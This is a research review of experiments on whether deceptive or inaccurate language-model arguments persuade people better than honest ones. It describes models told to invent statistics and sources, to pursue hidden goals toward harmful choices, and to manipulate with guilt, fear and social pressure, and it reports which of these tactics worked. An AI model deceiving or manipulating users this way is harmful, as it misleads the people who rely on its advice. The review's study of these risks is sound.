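# Do deceptive or less accurate AI arguments persuade better than honest ones, and what would that mean for moral advice?

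## What does it mean for a deceptive argument to persuade better than an honest one?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change what people believe by arguing with them. Researchers have measured this effect since the early 2020s, mostly in online experiments where participants state an opinion, read or discuss a model's arguments, and then state their opinion again. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems moved people's opinions further than 56 elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters, four of them world champions, had picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

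That could be good or bad news, depending on what the models argue for and how. Some researchers have found that models persuade better when they are allowed to make things up, or when they make many claims and more of them are false. Others have found no gain from lying, or that honest arguments persuade better. This matters especially to people who take moral advice from a chatbot, because they can't look up the right answer to a question such as whether to report a dishonest friend. They may have little to go on besides how convinced they feel.

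### Three comparisons that share a name

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "deceptive", which can mean several things. An experimenter can vary whether an argument's conclusion is true, check whether its supporting claims are accurate regardless of the conclusion, or tell one persuader to be honest and another to say whatever works.

Suppose a letting agent wants a tenant to believe that a damp flat is dry. The agent says that the landlord repainted in April, that the last tenant stayed six years and that nobody has complained since the spring. All of this is true, but the tenant comes away with a false belief. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering. Now suppose the flat really is dry, and the agent invents a surveyor's report that says so. This time the tenant acquires a true belief from a lie. The manager's instructions don't determine whether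 the agent's statements are true either. An agent told to say anything may have no need to lie about a good flat, while a scrupulous agent may unknowingly repeat a false story from the landlord.

The same combinations can occur with language models. A deceptive prompt allows or tells a model to invent facts or mislead in order to persuade, but the model may still make no false claims. Accuracy is the share of a model's fact-checkable claims that raters judge true, and an argument with low accuracy can still have a true conclusion.

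The main experiments differ in which of these they vary. *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024) had models write short arguments under four prompts, one of which let them make up facts, statistics and sources. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) checked the claims models made in political conversations. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had a model argue for or against a conspiracy theory. Two other papers used questions with a known answer and assigned the persuader either the right answer or the wrong one: *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong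 and colleagues, 2026).

| Experiment | True or false conclusion | Accurate or inaccurate claims | Honest or deceptive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No: policy opinions | No | Yes: three ordinary prompts and one that allowed invention |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | No: political opinions | Yes: across models, prompts and training methods | In one arm: a prompt to use fabricated information |
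| Costello and colleagues | Yes: against or for a conspiracy theory | Partly: claims rated on both sides | Across studies: a truth-only prompt in the third |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes: right or wrong quiz answer | No | Not separately |
| Jones and colleagues | Yes: right or wrong answer to a reasoning question | No | No: permission to invent throughout |

The "No" entries under conclusions limit what those experiments can show. Participants in Anthropic's experiment judged opinions, such as whether emotional AI companions need regulation, which nobody can mark true or false. Such an experiment can show whether being allowed to make things up helps a persuader, but not whether true conclusions persuade better than false ones.

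Terminology adds to the confusion. Liu and colleagues use "deceptive persuasion" to mean steering someone toward the wrong answer, regardless of how many of the persuader's statements are accurate. Jones and colleagues let their model give false information whether it was arguing for the correct answer or a wrong one, so any difference in persuasiveness between the two could not be due to a difference in what the model was allowed to say.

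### How researchers measure persuasion

Experiments usually measure persuasion by asking participants to rate their agreement with a statement before and after encountering an argument. Anthropic used a scale from 1 to 7 and subtracted the first rating from the second. Most of the later experiments use a scale from 0 to 100 and report results in percentage points.

A person's second rating can differ from the first even when nobody has argued for anything, because people reconsider or aren't paying attention, so many experiments include a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) define the persuasive effect as the average opinion after a persuasive conversation minus the average in a group that had no such conversation. If the persuaded group ends at 62 and the control group at 52, the effect is 10 points. In the 2026 contest with the debaters, the control group chatted with a model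 about a neutral topic, so that any effect of chatting itself would cancel out. Anthropic instead showed people arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water, and checked whether their ratings changed when they shouldn't. Costello and colleagues compared each group with its own starting ratings.

These points are an average over people, so an average of 10 may mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. The choice of summary can also change how large a result looks. In the 2026 contest, the AI systems beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, but among people who began opposed to the stance, 48% of those who talked with an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

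When a question has a right answer, researchers can instead measure persuader success, the share of cases in which a person ends up choosing the answer the persuader argued for. This measure can mislead because it includes people who would have chosen that answer anyway. Suppose 70% of people would get a question right by themselves. A persuader who argues for the right answer and changes nobody's mind still scores 70%, while one who argues for the wrong answer and changes nobody's mind scores 30%. The 40-point gap makes the argument for the right answer look more persuasive, even though neither argument had any effect.

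Liu and colleagues, who call the measure compliance, got around this by having a separate group take the quiz alone, which gives the rate of correct answers without any persuader. Jones and colleagues based their main tests on a final conversation in which the model always opposed the participant's first answer. They compared its success rate with the chance that the person would have switched anyway, which they set at (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's confidence in the first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. This chance is zero for someone who is certain and 50% for someone with no idea. At a confidence of 0.2 it is 40%, so a persuader who succeeds in 40% of such cases has done no better than chance. They also recorded how far confidence moved toward the persuader's answer, which captures people who wavered without switching.

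Supporting claims need a separate measure. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which they call information density. A second model with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. On samples that professional fact-checkers also assessed, the human and model results correlated strongly (0.87 for the counts and 0.84 for the scores). But scoring claims one at a time will miss paltering, so the letting agent with the damp flat would be rated fully accurate.

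Most of this evidence is self-reported and was collected within minutes of the argument. Anthropic pointed out that some participants may exaggerate their change of mind because they think the experimenter wants it, and that others may stay close to their first rating because they have just given it. These errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows how nearly they cancel out. Effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42% of the original effect remained a month after participants talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

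Some experimenters have therefore used real money. Liu and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers, so following bad advice cost them money. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could donate real money to Save the Children, and AI systems were more than three times as effective at raising donations as professional canvassers. This is good evidence that AI persuasion can affect behaviour, though people deciding whether to donate are not choosing between a true conclusion and a false one.

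### The truth advantage

With a measure in hand, the central quantity is a subtraction. The truth advantage is the amount by which arguments for true conclusions persuade more than comparable arguments for false ones:

truth advantage = effect toward true conclusions − effect toward false conclusions

If a model moves people 12 points toward true conclusions and 9 points toward false ones, its truth advantage is 3 points. If the figures are reversed, it has an inverted truth advantage of −3 points, meaning that it persuades people more toward false conclusions. Persuasive symmetry means that the model moves people equally far in both directions. The likelihood ratio is the probability that someone is persuaded of a claim if it is true, divided by the probability if it is false. It measures how strongly a change of mind counts as evidence for the claim.

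A fair comparison requires both arguments to have similar room to change a person's belief. Someone who already believes a true statement at 80 out of 100 can move up only 20 points but down 80, so the false side could seem more persuasive just because it has more room to move them. To address this, Costello and colleagues included only people who rated their chosen conspiracy theory between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it.

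It is also easy to read too much into a null result. Suppose an experiment estimates the truth advantage at 1 point, with a margin of error from −4 to +6. The researchers will report no significant difference, but the result is as compatible with a modest advantage for either side as it is with symmetry. Only a narrow margin around zero would be good evidence for symmetry.

### Why people expected truth to win

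Aristotle took the optimistic view in *Rhetoric* that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites. When a court decided wrongly, he blamed the speakers who had defended the right side badly. He thought that people have a sufficient natural instinct for truth, and that the facts do not support both sides equally, which makes true things practically always easier to prove and to believe. He allowed that some audiences cannot be taught, and he thought a speaker should be able to argue either side, if only to recognise and answer an unfair opponent.

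Aristotle's claim is about speakers of equal skill, which makes it unusually easy to test with a language model, since the same model can argue both sides. The claim also assumes that speakers work from the facts, which isn't true of a model that invents them.

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), had less faith in the individual listener. He wrote that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident. He trusted instead that wrong opinions gradually give way to fact and argument, provided that someone presents the facts and people hear the other side. But he denied that truth always survives persecution, calling the idea one of those "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and was put down each time. He thought that people are no more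 zealous for truth than for error, and that enough legal or social penalties will generally stop either. Truth's advantage, in his view, is that later generations can keep rediscovering it until it reappears in a more favorable period and takes hold.

That kind of advantage could be real and still not show up in a rating taken five minutes after a chat. Mill's process needs time and opposing voices, and most of these experiments involve one persuader and one short conversation. If they found that honest and deceptive arguments persuade equally well, that would count against Aristotle far more than against Mill.

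The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes the modern version of the optimistic case. In *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, his page for the book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he claims that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he argued from evolution that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If listeners had been easy to exploit, they would have evolved to stop listening. Since people do rely on one another's word, they must have some ability to sort good information from bad, which Mercier calls open vigilance. As evidence, he cites small logic and mathematics problems that most people first get confidently wrong, but change their minds about quite easily when given a good argument for the right answer.

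Those problems are a favourable case, because a listener can check every step of the argument without trusting the speaker. Listeners can't check claims about a classified document or a medical trial that way. Mercier thinks that people today more often err by rejecting true information than by accepting false information, since those who hold false beliefs about vaccines or elections have nearly always heard the correct version somewhere. Such stubbornness would weaken persuasion in general, without favouring true claims over false ones.

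### Why a persuader free of the facts might win instead

Costello and colleagues give both an optimistic argument and an opposing one. True claims may have more and better evidence behind them, which would favor honesty. But an argument can be compelling without evidence, and a persuader who doesn't have to be truthful can choose the most compelling argument, whether or not it is true.

A persuader who is free to make things up can still use every argument available to an honest one. In theory, then, their best argument is at least as persuasive as the best honest argument.

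In practice, a persuader who is free to lie can still do worse than an honest one. The persuader may misjudge which argument will work and invent something where a fact would have done better. A listener who catches one false claim may discount everything else, and a listener who knows that the speaker is free to lie may discount everything from the start. If people are good at noticing fabrication, as Mercier's account of vigilance suggests, much of what *D* adds to *H* is worthless.

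Even with perfect choice and a trusting listener, the argument only compares a persuader who may lie with one who may not, so it concerns the effect of the instruction. It gives no reason for false conclusions to persuade better than true ones, because a persuader arguing for the truth can also be allowed to lie and can invent a surveyor's report too. It does suggest that permission to lie will help the false side more, since that side has fewer good facts to draw on. Any advantage that true conclusions have between honest persuaders should therefore shrink once both may invent evidence, and at the limit the two sides would persuade equally well. For false conclusions to persuade better under the same rules, they would need some appeal of their own, such as novelty or a good fit with what the listener already suspects.

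## Do models told to deceive persuade better than models told to be honest?

In theory, permission to lie only gives a persuader more arguments to choose from. To test whether it makes language models more persuasive, researchers would ideally have one model argue twice for the same conclusion, once told to be truthful and once allowed to make things up, and compare how much each argument changes people's views. Most experiments so far fall short of this. Some researchers changed other parts of the prompt along with the permission, and others had the deceptive model argue for a different conclusion from the honest one.

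### Permission to invent evidence

An Anthropic experiment in April 2024 gave an early sign that lying might help models persuade. Five Claude models, including Claude 3 Opus, the strongest, wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on 28 policy topics, such as content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. Under three of the four prompts, the models had to make a case that would win over a sceptic, write as an expert in rhetoric, or use convincing logical reasoning. The fourth, deceptive prompt let them invent facts, statistics and sources.

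Anthropic reported that the deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall, but that ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds because the study's significance tests don't show whether the prompt's lead was more than chance. They compare models with one another and with human writers. The ranking comes from a bar chart that splits the results by model and prompt. If each model wrote one argument per claim under each prompt, every bar averages 56 arguments, with three readers per argument. Most of those readers either kept their first rating or moved by one point on the seven-point scale. The effects of the prompts also varied by model.

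Even a solid lead for the deceptive prompt would be hard to interpret, because it was the only one of the four prompts to mention statistics and sources. An argument that cites an invented survey may persuade readers simply because it cites a survey, and a real one might have worked just as well. Anthropic noted that logic and evidence worked better than rhetoric and emotional language, even when the evidence was inaccurate. Testing whether the inaccuracy helped would require comparing invented statistics with real ones.

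*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) came close to testing this. In the study, 33 people debated GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, over three rounds, on topics from a shortened version of Anthropic's list. Participants argued for their own view, and the model argued against it in replies of about 200 words. In the simple version, the prompt told the model to change the person's mind. In the statistics version, the prompt also told it to use realistic-looking statistics with sources, and allowed it to make them up if no real ones existed. Almost every statistic it quoted was made up. A personalized version gave the model the participant's age, job, education and personality scores. In a mixed version, three copies of the model discussed each reply in private. One focused on the participant's profile, one focused on statistics, and the third then wrote the reply.

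| Version | Average shift toward the model's side (7-point scale) | Chance of any shift toward it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.78 ± 0.46 | 43% |
| Fabricated statistics | 0.82 ± 0.45 | 44% |
| Personalized | 0.48 ± 0.47 | 34% |
| Mixed | 1.15 ± 0.45 | 51% |

Fabricated statistics therefore gained 0.04 points over the simple prompt. With 33 debates per version, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 0.6 points either way, so the fabrications could have done anything from wiping out most of the model's persuasiveness to nearly doubling it. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for firm conclusions. They also didn't test a version that held the model to genuine statistics, so even a larger sample wouldn't have shown whether models told to deceive persuade better than models told to be honest.

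The mixed version did best, which Timm and colleagues take as a sign that participants weren't sceptical of the invented numbers. But its lead, too, is within the margin of error, and it differed from the other versions in several ways, including the chance to plan a reply before writing it.

Their transcripts suggest why inventing evidence might add so little. In one debate, a participant argued that companies should have to be more open about their effect on the climate. The model replied with made-up figures on how much the reporting would cost the companies, which are unlikely to sway someone who wants them regulated. Even an invented statistic has to be relevant to the person's concerns, and GPT-4o-mini's often weren't. Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger 2025 study also included a prompt to use fabricated information, and it didn't increase persuasion.

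Permission to lie is also a poor guide to how much a model lies. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of the field, says that perhaps the most crucial open question is how much models actually use and rely on deceptive techniques when they persuade. Experiments that report only the prompt and the change in opinion can't answer it. If a model that is allowed to make things up mostly sticks to facts, finding no difference in persuasion is little evidence about how well lies persuade.

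### When the deceptive model also takes the wrong side

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that deception persuades better, in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They showed 589 Americans 20 true and false news headlines each. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI and could then revise their rating. About half the participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is TRUE", and the rest also saw a short explanation. The feedback was wrong about half the time, which participants learned only at the end.

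The researchers gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a dozen sample explanations from journalists' fact-checks and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...". Despite the title, they did not tell the model to deceive. They called an explanation honest if it defended the right verdict and deceptive if it defended the wrong one. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", and the deceptive explanation supported it by describing a nationwide bus tour.

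By this definition, deceptive explanations persuaded better than honest ones. They changed ratings by 0.40 points more on true headlines and 0.29 points more on false headlines. Both differences were statistically significant, though the researchers had not preregistered this comparison.

Danry and colleagues measured the change as the absolute difference between the two ratings, which counts movement in either direction and ignores how much room each person had to move. If people already lean toward the right answer, this measure favours the deceptive AI, which has more room to move them. The published averages allow a rough correction. If nearly everyone who moved did so toward the AI's verdict, participants must have started at about 3.3 on true headlines and 2.0 on false ones.

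| Headline and verdict | Average before (estimated) | Average after | Movement | Share of the available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True headline, honest AI says "true" | 3.3 | 3.8 | 0.54 | 32% |
| True headline, deceptive AI says "false" | 3.3 | 2.4 | 0.94 | 41% |
| False headline, honest AI says "false" | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.39 | 39% |
| False headline, deceptive AI says "true" | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.68 | 23% |

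The deceptive AI moved participants more points than the honest one on both true and false headlines. But as a share of the average distance participants could have moved, its effect was larger on true headlines and much smaller on false ones. The deceptive AI looks even weaker when compared with an honest AI that gave the same verdict. An AI that said "false" covered about 40% of the distance whether or not it was right, while an AI that said "true" covered 32% when it was right and 23% when it was wrong. This measure is crude because each participant had a different distance to move, but a finding that reverses under another reasonable measure is weak evidence.

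About seven-tenths of the effect appeared when the AI gave a wrong verdict with no explanation. Compared with an honest verdict, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation widened the gap to 1.03. For true headlines, the wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.01 points, and adding the explanation widened the gap to 1.41. (The paper gives 1.72 as the drop for true headlines, but in the regression that number is the difference between the effects on true and false headlines.)

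Explanations made the AI's verdicts more persuasive, and they strengthened wrong verdicts more than right ones. This is the best evidence in the study that a deceptive argument has some persuasive power of its own. In a parallel experiment, 610 people judged trivia statements. Wrong verdicts swayed them too, but adding explanations to those verdicts made no significant difference. At least one trivia item may also have been mislabeled. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes an example that marks the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange, which it is. If the experiment used that item with those labels, participants who believed the "deceptive" AI were correct.

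Danry and colleagues also looked for what might protect people from deceptive explanations. They called an explanation logically valid if the verdict had to be right whenever the explanation was true, and invalid otherwise. Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines significantly less when they were invalid. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference, so it may take a better argument to make people believe a falsehood than to make them doubt a truth.

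The researchers gave participants a cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In earlier research, people who scored well on such tests were better at spotting false news. In this study, high scorers did not resist the deceptive AI significantly better than others, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. People who trusted the AI more were more easily misled by wrong verdicts given without an explanation, and adding an explanation did not significantly widen the gap between them and less trusting participants. People who thought they knew a lot about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. However, they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel well informed.

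Better measurement would not remove the main obstacle to reading this as a result about deception. In this experiment the deceptive AI always argued for the wrong verdict and the honest AI always argued for the right one. The gap between them therefore combines two quantities, which a little algebra can separate. Write E(honest, true) for the persuasive effect of an honest argument for a true conclusion, and so on for the other combinations. The experiment measures

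E(deceptive, false) − E(honest, true)

and adding and subtracting E(honest, false) turns this into

[E(deceptive, false) − E(honest, false)] − [E(honest, true) − E(honest, false)]

The first bracket is what a persuader on the wrong side gains by deceiving, and the second is the truth advantage between honest persuaders. A measured gap of 3 points could mean that deceiving gains 5 points and the truth advantage offsets 2 of them. It could also mean that deceiving gains nothing and false conclusions persuade 3 points better than true ones. In the first case, a rule against lying would make models much less persuasive when they argue for falsehoods, but in the second it would not change how persuasive they are.

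To tell them apart, an experimenter needs the missing term, E(honest, false), which stands for an honest persuader arguing for the wrong side. Such a persuader could be sincerely mistaken, or could mislead with true statements, as the letting agent did with the damp flat. Adding a persuader who lies for a true conclusion would also help, because with all four combinations the experimenter could see whether lying helps the wrong side more than the right one. Costello and colleagues went part of the way by adding a prompt that told their model to make only true claims.

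The same problem affects *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The study gave 233 people hypothetical problems about money or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the problems with either a neutral assistant that tried to help them or a manipulative one that secretly aimed to steer them toward a harmful option. In the personal problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. In the financial problems, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative assistant. With the neutral one it was 28% according to the paper's results section, or 36% according to its abstract. But the neutral assistant wasn't trying to persuade anyone to choose a harmful option, so the study shows that an assistant with a persuasive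 goal is more persuasive than one without. An openly partisan assistant that told no lies might have been just as persuasive as the manipulative one.

### Changing the tactics while keeping the goal

A fairer comparison uses Sabour and colleagues' third assistant, which had the same kind of hidden aim as the manipulative one, plus a list of established psychological tactics such as charm, guilt trips, false urgency and fabricated information. The tactics didn't make it more persuasive overall. Participants switched to harmful options in 59.6% of the financial cases and 41.5% of the personal ones, almost exactly the same rates as with the assistant that had only the aim. The list may even have made the hidden aim easier to notice. In the financial problems, 29% of people who talked with the tactical assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% for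 the manipulative one. However, the tactical assistant rarely lied outright. It used fabricated information in only 4% of its replies about money and 2% of those about personal conflicts, and relied far more on making people feel good.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of the instruction itself on a much larger scale and with a newer model. They recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India to consider a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. About two-thirds discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and social pressure.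 In the other half, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The remaining third read cards slanted toward one side instead of talking to an AI.

The researchers counted persuasion as successful if people who began on the opposite side switched, or if people who began neutral or in agreement strengthened their view by moving at least half of the remaining way to the end of the scale.

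| Outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model told not to deceive | Cards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance: switched sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health: switched sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened view | 59% | 50% | 58% |

On policy issues, the instruction to manipulate made no significant difference to persuasion, although the model clearly followed it. A second model checked the transcripts and found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies with the instruction and 8.8% without it. The samples are large enough to rule out a big gain from manipulation, but not a small one. For switching sides, the 3-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

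In finance, manipulation produced a modest gain in one of the two rows, significantly increasing the share of people who strengthened their view. The gap was largest in health, where 55% switched sides with manipulation and 41% without. But the health model told not to deceive did worse than a set of cards, which suggests that something had gone wrong with it. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues think built-in safeguards on health topics may have kept the model close to the information in its prompt. The supplements were also fictitious, so a model that couldn't invent anything had only a few lines of product description to draw on. If the supplements had been real, it could have cited real evidence, and the gap might have been smaller.

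The effect on what people did with their money was even weaker. In the policy conversations, about 15% of participants donated part of their bonus, whichever instruction the model had. In finance, 62% staked extra money on their chosen strategy after talking with the manipulative model and 60% after talking with the other, a difference that could also be due to chance.

Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded where it maligned an outside group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, in which case the resistance explains both the appeal and the failure to persuade.

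This design avoids the problem in the headline experiment, because the side the model argued for did not depend on whether it was told to manipulate. The two prompts still differ in more than honesty, since one includes instructions to use emotional and social pressure and the other forbids making things up. The eight tactics the researchers tracked did not include making up statistics, so the experiment is a better test of manipulation in general than of fabricated evidence.

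The more honest model was also not honest in the everyday sense, because it hid its goal from the participant and argued for one side. Its instructions did not require it to mention the other side. Such a model can be very persuasive using only true statements, by choosing favourable ones and supplying many of them.

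## Why do arguments with more claims persuade more and contain more errors?

In three large experiments on political opinions, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models and prompts that persuaded people most also tended to make the most factual claims and to get a larger share of them wrong. A model that makes more claims usually makes more true ones as well as more false ones, so this result alone doesn't show that falsehoods persuade. The limited evidence available suggests that the false claims weren't what made the arguments more persuasive.

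### How the experiments worked

The experiments took place between December 2024 and May 2025 with 42,357 adults in the UK. The published total of 76,977 participants is higher because it counts some people more than once. Each person chatted with a language model for up to ten turns about a political stance, such as "the UK should allow police to use live facial recognition in public spaces". The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

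The study used 707 stances and 19 models, from open models small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, then among the most advanced models from OpenAI and xAI. Each model had instructions to persuade the person without revealing that this was its goal.

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several factors to find out what makes a model persuasive. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect. Giving the model personal details about the participant added only 0.4 points. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart, although they were probably the same size and differed only in the later stages of their training.

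The researchers also gave each model one of eight prompts at random. The table shows the results from the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

| Prompt | What the model had to do | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the basic prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present new facts, studies and expert opinions | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Debate | Argue like a professional advocate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
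| Mixed | Choose freely among the other strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about people's experiences | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 4.3 | 0 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | 2.4 | −3.5 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's own moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |

The information prompt was the most persuasive, moving people 10.60 points on average across all three experiments, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Techniques that campaigners and psychologists recommend for changing minds, such as deep canvassing, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. These techniques may work better when a person uses them, since people may not care much whether a machine listens to them.

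### What an extra claim is worth

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the prompts and estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, with a margin of error from 0.23 to 0.38. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

These figures don't mean that adding one more fact makes an argument 0.30 points more persuasive, because the researchers randomly assigned prompts, not numbers of claims, and the prompts differ in other ways. The information prompt also included instructions to lead with the best evidence, use analogies, correct misconceptions and build a logical case. Any of these could have made the arguments more persuasive.

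The kind of claim matters too. The norms prompt produced almost as many claims as the debate prompt, but it was less persuasive than the basic prompt, which produced about a third as many claims. A statement that people's neighbours support a policy is a factual claim, but perhaps it doesn't give them much reason to support the policy themselves.

Each extra claim also seems to add less persuasion when there are already many. In the second round of conversations in the first experiment, the information prompt added about 6 claims and 2.7 points over the basic prompt, or 0.41 points per claim. In the third experiment, it added about 17 claims and 2.8 points, or 0.16 points per claim. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, but the twenty-fifth fact in a nine-minute chat probably matters less than the fifth.

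The model that counted the claims may have been measuring some feature of writing style instead. The researchers repeated the analysis using participants' ratings of how much they had learned from the conversation and got similar results. This makes a counting error unlikely, although people who have just changed their minds may also be more inclined to say they learned something.

More claims may persuade better because people change their opinions when they learn something relevant, which is the explanation Hackenburg and colleagues favour. They cite earlier research in which new information moved people's political views toward the side it supported, largely regardless of what they believed beforehand. Another possibility is that a long run of facts makes the model look like an expert, so people defer to it without weighing each fact. In that case, they would probably miss false claims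 that they might have noticed if they had weighed each one. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation, or about one every 20 seconds in a nine-minute chat, which leaves little time to check any of them.

### Selecting the most persuasive reply

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive without telling them how to argue. They used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies.

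They started with 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, for which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. They cut each conversation off after the first turn, after the second, and so on, and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuaded the person would be at the end. They also trained it to predict other things, such as the person's next reply, so that it wouldn't learn chance patterns in the data. This copy served as the reward model in the later experiments. Each time a participant sent a message, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, the reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

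On two open models from Meta's Llama family, this method added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. The smaller model's effect rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, which made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The selected replies contained 1.15 more claims per conversation, and the share of claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. On commercial models, the method added only about 0.6 points and did not significantly change accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

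The reward model predicted how persuasive a reply would be without assessing its accuracy, so any false claims in a high-scoring reply stayed in.

But the extra claims would explain only about 15% of the gain, since 1.15 more claims at 0.30 points each would add about 0.35 points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else in the replies, such as how well they answered what the person had just said. Information density is therefore a good sign that an argument is persuasive, but only part of the reason it persuades.

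### Why more claims means more errors

Overall, 81% of the 466,769 claims counted as accurate, but accuracy varied widely. The table gives results for the commercial models in the third experiment. The last column shows the persuasive effect compared with the control group. The numbers of accurate and inaccurate claims are approximate because they come from multiplying the average number of claims by the average accuracy.

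| Model and prompt | Claims | Accuracy | Accurate claims | Inaccurate claims | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), other prompts | 2.9 | 90% | 2.6 | 0.3 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), information prompt | 10.9 | 84% | 9.2 | 1.7 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5, other prompts | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.5, information prompt | 22.3 | 72% | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), other prompts | 9.4 | 78% | 7.4 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
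| GPT-4o (March 2025), information prompt | 27.8 | 62% | 17.3 | 10.5 | 15.4 |
| Grok-3, other prompts | 13.0 | 73% | 9.5 | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| Grok-3, information prompt | 35.3 | 45% | 15.8 | 19.4 | 11.8 |

With the information prompt, the accuracy of the March 2025 GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. The number of accurate claims more than doubled, from about 7 to about 17, but inaccurate claims rose proportionally more, from 2 to more than 10. A participant who became more supportive after such a conversation had heard many more true and false claims, and we can't tell from the accuracy figure which of them mattered.

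The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) carried out the study with several universities. Its *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that the errors arise because models making more and more claims eventually run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker material. The table fits this idea, because the more claims the information prompt added, the less accurate those claims were. For the August 2024 GPT-4o, the prompt added about 8 claims, which work out at 82% accurate. For GPT-4.5 it added 14, at 66%. For the March 2025 GPT-4o it added 18, at 54%, and for Grok-3 it added 22, at 28%.

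Another possible explanation is that the information prompt asked for specific studies and for facts the person was unlikely to know. A precise figure from an obscure study is easier to get wrong than a general remark. If this caused the errors, claims would be less accurate from the first message onwards, whereas if the model was running out of facts, they would get worse as the conversation went on. Comparing early and late claims in the same conversations would help to tell these explanations apart.

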